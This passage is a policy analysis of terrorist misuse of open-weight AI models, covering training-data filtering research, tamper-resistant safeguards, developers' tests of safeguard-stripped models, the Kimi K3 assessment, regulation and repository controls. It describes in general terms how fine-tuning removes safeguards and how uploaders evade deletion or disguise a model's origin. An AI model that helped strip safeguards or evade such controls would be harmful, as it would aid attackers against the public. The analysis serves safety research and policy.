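An annual assessment could fill some gaps in the evidence, especially if companies gave the department their figures on bans and referrals. But a focus on terrorist groups might leave out lone attackers, who account for many of the known cases in the West. The bill also would not require companies to refuse requests, share warnings or call the police.

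Pfluger (2026) separately asked GAO to examine how AI has changed terrorism and how federal agencies work with technology companies to disrupt it. GAO accepted the request in March but was waiting for staff to become available. This review could be more useful than the covert tests Hassan requested for deciding who should receive a company's warning and what they should do with it.

Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and safety. The committee could ask the four companies what they changed after GAO's tests, how they decide to contact the police and what they tell one another about banned users. CCDH wants the EU to apply its Digital Services Act to all chatbots and to treat the largest standalone ones as very large search engines. It also wants stronger requirements for companies to assess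 and reduce the risks of the AI they build into large platforms.

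## Whether a model can be protected after release

Companies that host a model can keep improving its safeguards for as long as the service runs. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish this work before publishing the weights. After that, any remaining protection is either built into the weights or depends on the websites and companies that distribute the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

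A model whose safeguards have been removed can share whatever it learned in training, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. If someone then removed the safeguards, the model would comply with dangerous requests but lack the information to answer them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology for the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed documents containing terms from a warning list, about 8 per cent of the main training data. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on these questions but no worse than the others on unrelated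 subjects.

To see whether the protection would last, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as many as models protected only by later training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues do not regard this as a high barrier in itself, since anyone able to start fine-tuning a model could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and making truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

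Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, to lose less useful text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

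Filtering worked better as Rathi and Radford's models got larger. But Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest model, and the trend may not continue that far. A very capable model might also infer some of the removed information from the data its developers left in.

OpenAI had less success with its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is compatible with the other two. Casper and colleagues say such comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they filtered.

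Even good filtering would not fully prevent terrorist use. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a beginner who relies on a chatbot to find reliable sources more than an organisation with its own manuals. It also doesn't make a model more likely to refuse requests, so a version with its safeguards removed could still encourage someone who was thinking about violence.

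Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best when developers can leave out a whole area of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics and for general behaviors such as refusing requests. Planning an attack with a vehicle takes knowledge of streets, crowds and timetables, and removing all of that would make the model much less useful to everyone else. Filtering is therefore most promising for biological weapons, which played no part in the plots and attacks described so far.

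### Making safeguards hard to remove

Developers can also train a model to keep its safeguards when somebody tries to remove them. In one approach, they repeatedly simulate an attack on the safeguards during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. Another approach disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects so that it can't form a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues combined the second approach with filtering and got better protection against some attacks than either gave alone.

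The researchers also tried teaching their models false information. They had another AI rewrite documents on dangerous biology to include mistakes, then added these documents to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models often answered more test questions correctly afterwards. The researchers suspect the false documents had made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

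Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have repeatedly defeated published defences, including some designed to resist tampering. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The researchers conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it take a lot of resources.

The cost of removing a model's safeguards is a weaker barrier than it seems, because only one person or group has to pay it. If it cost $50,000, almost no lone attacker would spend that much, but a company or a group of hobbyists might do so for reasons unrelated to terrorism and then upload the result. If 5,000 people downloaded the modified model, the work would have cost $10 per user, and none of them would have needed the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

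Developers might eventually be able to hold back part of a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gathers selected abilities into separate parts of the model during pre-training, so the developer can leave those parts out of the published file. So far researchers have demonstrated it only on a small scale. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's permission is also a long way off for large models. Both methods would reduce the openness that people want from these releases.

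### Testing a model before publishing it

Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards and publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks they should restrict the release or cancel it. He estimates that a competent team could do the test in a few weeks.

OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss in August 2025, though Hadley later wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with one. For the test, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, imitating an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

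The altered model still did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better at biology than the best open-weight models from other developers, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the real difference may have been smaller. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

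Another AI company, Thinking Machines, did something similar in July 2026 with two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave no more help than open-weight models people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and the company published the weights.

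In both tests, the developer removed the safeguards and released the model anyway. The decision therefore depended entirely on what the altered model could do, which each developer judged largely by comparison with models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes a trial with human participants in which Beam, another open-weight model, gave no more help relevant to biological weapons than a comparable open model.

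This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But it lets the danger grow in small steps. Suppose each new model is 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the best one available. Every developer could accurately call its contribution small, but after ten releases the best available model would be about 63 per cent more useful than at the start. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as the latest step.

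The published tests also left out most of what terrorists do. The tests of altered models covered hacking and weapons that could cause mass casualties, because developers worry most about these. Hadley's proposal would be more useful for preventing terrorism if developers also asked the altered model about secrecy, target selection and conventional weapons, and compared its answers with the results of an ordinary search.

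### What was known about Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment of the hosted version.

The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On another test, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

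The institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and the network they used had no active defenders. They updated their page in August, after the weights came out, but still described only their tests of the hosted version. AISI had said it intended to test the downloadable model too.

The assessment left the main questions about terrorism open because it did not cover weapons or attack planning, or test whether people could remove the remaining safeguards without damaging the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* later reported that K3 scored 77 per cent on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to chemical threats, against 62 per cent for Beam. This suggests that K3 contains a good deal of information about chemistry, but the questions did not test whether it could help someone make a weapon.

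None of this shows that K3 is especially dangerous in a terrorist's hands. But anyone who wanted to know whether it was could find out only after the release, when a bad result could no longer change Moonshot's decision to release it.

### What governments require

The main American policy on new models is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to offer developers a voluntary review. Developers who take part can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not require a licence to publish a model, and it does not mention terrorism. A model good at planning attacks but poor at hacking would not qualify for the review.

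CAISI also has agreements with several large AI companies to test models before release. Hadley lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. He lists no Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, although several of the most capable open-weight models come from China. He says the agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they include some of the ways terrorists might misuse a model but leave out most conventional attacks. Tech Against Terrorism complains more generally that Western governments' reviews treat terrorism as a secondary concern.

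The EU has compulsory rules for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including models released under an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the AI Act and its code of practice, these developers must evaluate their models, test how they respond to hostile users, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. None of these duties is specific to terrorism, so a developer could examine terrorist misuse in its evaluation or concentrate on other dangers.

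Under the EU rules, someone who alters a model can also become legally responsible for it as a provider if the change significantly affects its abilities or systemic risk. This could matter for a company that strips the safeguards from a leading model and sells access to it. The rule would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous person who uploads an altered model from outside the EU, and the small models that run on home computers may not count as systemic risks.

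China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures could clarify responsibilities, but warnings and prohibitions will not stop someone who already plans to break the law.

### What repositories and inference providers can do

A repository can delete a model, restrict downloads to approved users, or close the uploader's account. Tech Against Terrorism thinks intervening at repositories is better than banning open models outright.

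Removing a model's safeguards does not seem to break Hugging Face's content policies by itself, since uploaders openly advertise it for thousands of models on the site. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that do violate their policies. Testing every model would be expensive, and an uploader can repost a deleted model under a new name.

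Software that infers which original model a file descends from could help repositories find altered copies, even if the uploader disguises their origin. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such methods with some effort. They also report that altered versions uploaded by other people often lack the original model's restrictions on use.

Deciding what to remove is at least as difficult as finding it. Hugging Face could reasonably ban models made for a terrorist group or advertised for attacks, but this would affect very few files. A ban on every model that answers harmful requests would affect far more, including those that novelists, security researchers and police use. The repository could instead limit such models to people who identify themselves and explain why they need them, though this would put off some honest users who want privacy.

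Model repositories have little to report to the police. They may know that someone downloaded a model with its safeguards removed, but not what the person asked it. Nearly everyone who downloads such a model has no connection with terrorism, so a list of their names would be almost useless to investigators.

Inference providers can see what their customers ask, and can filter and record it even if the model never refuses. They could also refuse to run models whose safeguards have been removed, or notify the police about a specific threat, but they would face the same problems with false alarms and privacy as OpenAI or Anthropic.

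These controls are most useful for very large models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the model's download size as 1.56 terabytes. Holding that in memory would take about 20 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would take more. A lone attacker would therefore almost certainly need a provider or rented machines. A company that only rents out machines may not be able to see what its customers ask the model, but it knows who is paying.

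Hadley wants providers to check customers who run stripped models "at scale". These checks would do little to stop a single plotter, whose use would be tiny. They could catch websites that rent computers to sell access to a stripped model, and closing one would cut off all its users. The checks would only work if most providers made them, because a website refused by one provider could move to another in a country with looser rules.

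All these measures depend on an intermediary, which users of open-weight models do not always need. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to anyone who obtains a copy. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can pass it on directly or, if the model is small enough, run it at home. These measures therefore make misuse less convenient but do not prevent it.

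### The case for open models

Supporters of open models think these risks are often worth taking, partly for privacy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that an open model gives users a dependable base that its developer cannot change or withdraw. A hospital that has spent a year checking a model could keep using the same version. But the developer also cannot withdraw a dangerous model once it has been released.

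Safety researchers also need open models. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusal is only because they could examine the weights. OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that screen content according to a written policy. A small website that can't afford to build its own filter could use one to detect requests for help with violence.

Open models also reduce dependence on a few companies and can be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long test cost $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on two of Anthropic's hosted models. The cheaper model was less capable, but it would be good enough for many users.

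*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most capable models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open models. Each position fits the company's business fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models, NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing models. These interests are a reason to examine the companies' arguments carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

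### Restricting only the most capable releases

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Models have improved greatly since then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Both arguments are reasonable, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed the way a mistaken restriction can.

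Tse and colleagues propose a compromise that reserves the heaviest testing and outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best hosted ones. Models that match the best hosted ones would get standard tests, and those well below would get light checks. They also want a lower threshold for calling an open-weight model dangerous, since its developer cannot add controls later. This would place little burden on most developers and concentrate effort on the releases that add most to what people can already do.

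The compromise works better against mass-casualty weapons and hacking than against lone attackers. Someone who wants privacy will probably use a small model on a home computer, well below the threshold for the strict rules. Extending those rules to small models would burden thousands of developers and achieve little, since similar models are already available. Restricting the most capable models could still delay small models from becoming as capable.

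Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company can watch for misuse at each stage and stop if it finds a serious problem.

Staged release clearly helps computer security, because defenders can use the extra time to find and repair weaknesses. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time. A delay would help police much less, because they have no equivalent of a software update that would protect every crowded street, though they could use the time to learn what kinds of help people were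 seeking.

### Tests of whether protection is possible

The most informative experiment on filtering would compare two large models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were much smaller than today's leading ones and were not trained to act as chatbots. Researchers could filter out a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, so that nobody would learn anything dangerous if the protection failed.

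Outside teams would then try to restore the missing knowledge. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Each team could have the budget of one of these groups and would record the money, time and expertise it used. It should also be allowed to connect the model to a search engine, since an attacker could. Volunteers would use the restored model for a practical task, because multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of how much it would help someone.

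Filtering would offer real protection if restoring the removed knowledge remained harder than getting the same help elsewhere, even as models grew. If professional teams restored it cheaply and ordinary users could download their work, developers would have to decide on each release as if the model had never been filtered.

A developer with a promising method of tamper resistance could use it to protect a harmless restriction and offer a reward to anyone who removed the restriction without damaging the model. The competition should stay open for at least a year, since attackers would have longer than that. A single success that other people could copy would show that the method had failed.

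Repositories could test whether deletion works by removing a random half of a group of similar stripped models. Researchers would count how many copies reappeared over the next six months and how far total downloads fell. They could also open accounts with inference providers, ask to run a stripped model, and record which companies refused or asked questions. If the deleted models were back within days, repositories would gain little by removing more of them. If downloads stayed low, deletion would probably stop many impulsive users from getting one, though a patient organisation could still find a copy.
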